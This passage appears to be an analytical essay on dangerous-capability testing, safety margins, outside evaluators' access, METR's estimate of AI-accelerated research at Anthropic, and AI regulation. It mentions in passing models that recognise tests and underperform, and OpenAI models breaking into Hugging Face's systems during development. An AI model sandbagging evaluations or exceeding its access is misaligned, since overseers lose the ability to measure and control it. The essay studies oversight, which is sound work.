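Only the better test brings the probability below 1%, so only that test supports a release without the precaution. A developer that never tested and always took the precaution would lose 10 units, which is less than a developer that relied on the weaker test would lose. A test is useful in this decision only if it detects the ability in at least 83% of the models that have it.

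The answer also depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 10% instead of 5% still has a probability of 1.2% after a negative result from the better test, and should still want the precaution. Two people can therefore agree about the test and the costs but disagree about the release. If the harm were 10,000 units, the precaution would be worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, and the test would have to catch about 98% of models with the ability for a negative result to justify skipping it.

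Developers seldom know what share of models with the ability their tests would catch. They could measure this by running the tests on models known to have it, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such results for red-teaming. Repeating a weak test helps only if its errors are independent. If three independent tests each caught half of the models with the ability, three negative results would lower the probability that the model has it to 0.9%. But if all three tests miss the ability because the model recognises tests and underperforms, the second and third provide no further evidence.

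Real precautions are also imperfect. Suppose the better test is positive and the developer can withhold the model at a loss of 100 units. If the developer instead releases it with safeguards that stop 90% of the harm, the total expected loss would be about 42, so release is better than withholding. If the safeguards stop only half the harm, the total would be about 171, and withholding is better. A decision to release with safeguards therefore requires evidence about the safeguards as well as the model.

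Nobody can estimate the harm from a real model this precisely, but the calculation helps people who disagree about a release find out which number they disagree about.

### Safety margins

A safety margin is the distance between the level at which an ability becomes dangerous and the lower level at which the developer acts. It has to allow for errors in the test, abilities that testers failed to elicit, and improvements that users discover after release.

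Suppose a 10% success rate on some task would be dangerous, and the developer expects better tools to double the model's success rate before the next test. The developer should then add safeguards unless the test shows that the current rate is below 5%. If the model succeeds once in 100 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 4.7%, so it passes, but a second success would raise the bound to 6.2% and the model would fail. Without the allowance for better tools, the model could succeed four times and still pass. A measured rate of 2% can therefore justify safeguards even when the danger begins at 10%.

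A wider margin requires more test attempts. If the developer expected a fourfold improvement, it would have to show that the model's current success rate was below 2.5%. Even if the model failed all 100 attempts, that would not be enough, because its true success rate could still be 3%.

A margin also does little good if the developer can ignore it. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each capability threshold with a required level of protection, and pausing development or deployment if the company can't provide it. Most of the frameworks they examined use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pauses, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

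### Releases in 2025 that developers could not clear

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It could remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

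OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and switched on the safeguards that level requires.

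One objection is that this approach requires precautions merely because a company doesn't know what its model can do. Nobody can prove that an ability is completely absent, so a company could fail to rule out almost anything, and the worse its tests, the more precautions it would have to take. Some of the burden falls on users, such as biologists whose legitimate questions the filters block.

The companies had reasons for suspicion besides the inconclusive test. Models were improving quickly at biology, and o3 had outscored most virologists on a hard written test. A company that released its model without safeguards after an inconclusive test would also be deciding without knowing the risk, but the public would bear that risk. Requiring precautions puts the cost on the developer, which can reduce it by paying for a better test.

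I find no way to stretch this reply to very expensive precautions.

 

If stopping the development of leading models altogether cost 500 units in the worked example, the probability that the model has the ability would have to exceed 50% to justify stopping. Filters and better security cost far less, and a company can reverse them.

The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, in which participants could use Claude Opus 4, found no significant benefit for novices. This doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake, because the results appeared nine months after Anthropic's decision and didn't rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

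### How much outsiders can see

Outside evaluators can catch abilities that a developer's own tests miss, but only if the developer gives them enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They propose three levels, which depend mainly on the first two:

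| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | They also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | They have full access and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

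With more access, evaluators should miss fewer dangerous abilities. They can also repeat tests and investigate surprising results, which can prevent false alarms. More time helps for the same reasons. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar model. A negative result from such a short evaluation may be closer to a negative result from the weaker test in the worked example than to one from the better test.

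Access also has risks, because evaluators could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure document rooms and records of who opened which files. Technical methods may also help. Google DeepMind has begun a trial of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents as a way to build trust in benchmarks.

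The timing of access may matter as much as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face's systems, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't assess by questioning a model. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It is preparing to offer this service and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports its point about timing.

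### Access and evidence

Several companies have now promised outsiders access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the resulting evaluations are useful. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and publish only a verdict, leaving readers unable to judge whether the evidence supported it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. She argues that other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could reach their own conclusions. Publication could also help readers tell careful evaluators from those that are too friendly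 to the companies they assess.

Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. The conflict between secrecy and openness is probably worst when evaluators investigate how fast a company is improving its models, because the most informative evidence may also show competitors how to improve theirs faster.

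### METR's assessment of Anthropic

This conflict arose in METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

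METR's access doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels. It had a lot of information and time, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. An evaluator's report is therefore more informative if it describes each kind of access separately.

The main public evidence for METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Someone with only this evidence could conclude that progress had probably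 accelerated, but not by how much.

METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing details of bottlenecks are especially important because they bear on whether the acceleration will continue.

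Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa notes that the METR team was not unanimous about the estimate. The redactions are therefore a poor reason to change one's own estimate much in either direction.

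METR disclosed several problems with the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures make the report more credible, but they show how much an evaluator depends on the company it evaluates.

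The terms have improved, however. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher review to appear. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the new arrangement as "employee-like access".

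### A threshold of two

The assessment matters for a decision because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

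According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but below a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was true of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most for a threshold of exactly two.

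METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning threshold should include a safety margin, so that models cross it before they become dangerous. In November, Cotra concluded that the threshold had apparently been crossed, while Anthropic had written in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

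METR's estimate doesn't quite settle this disagreement. It compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, while the threshold refers to the fastest earlier rate. METR's range of plausible figures was also wide, so the result depends mostly on whether the company acts once it has shown that it crossed the threshold or once it can't rule this out. The 2025 releases followed the second rule, which would also make sense here if the response is a small burden compared with the possible harm.

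Members of the UK Parliament have tried to see the missing evidence. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

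Byrne's request addresses the stated reason for secrecy fairly well, since a committee can read a document without passing it to competitors. The committee would still need technical advisers to judge the evidence, and each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely. A second evaluator with the same access as METR might be better than the committee at finding mistakes, but it wouldn't be accountable to voters.

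### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind has described its own acceleration in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

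In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Both accounts could be true. AI's contribution may have grown between the two, or AI may have taken over work that people would otherwise have done, without making overall progress much faster. "A major factor" is also too vague to compare with METR's estimate for Anthropic. To resolve the difference, Google DeepMind would have to publish its rate of progress over a stated period and estimate what the rate would have been without AI. For now, the detailed October figures are better evidence than the interview, although they are older and come from the company.

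### What developers must do before release

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues think the code's definitions of "appropriate" correspond to their three levels of access, but the code doesn't specify what evaluators should get in practice.

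California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because vague promises are harder to break than precise ones, this penalty may discourage developers from setting clear thresholds. Neither the European nor the Californian rules require a regulator to approve a model before release.

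The federal arrangement in the United States is formally voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

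Outsiders know little about the standards that officials apply. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reports that the government released 132 pages of records after a lawsuit, but describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. If developers don't know which abilities could block a release, they can't easily design tests for them, and the public can't tell whether officials treat companies equally.

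In September, several companies also signed an accord pledging to the White House that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. How much the audits add will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

### A wait before the next model

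Most of these arrangements concern release, but an unreleased model can help build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they let a much stronger model help build the next one. White describes this delay as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause.

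The wait would give evaluators much more time than the few days they have sometimes had. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, so a similar investigation would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A laboratory trial like the one in 2025 would take much longer than 90 days, so for some dangers evaluators would have to rely on faster tests or prepare trials before the model was ready.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Rules that established companies help write can protect them from competition, but a wait that applied only to much stronger models would rarely affect small developers. The plan's other duties might burden them more.

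The harder problem is defining "much stronger". A limit based on pretraining loss would miss gains from later training, and benchmark scores become less informative as models approach the maximum score. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing many slightly stronger models, none of which exceeded the limit by itself. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full wait.
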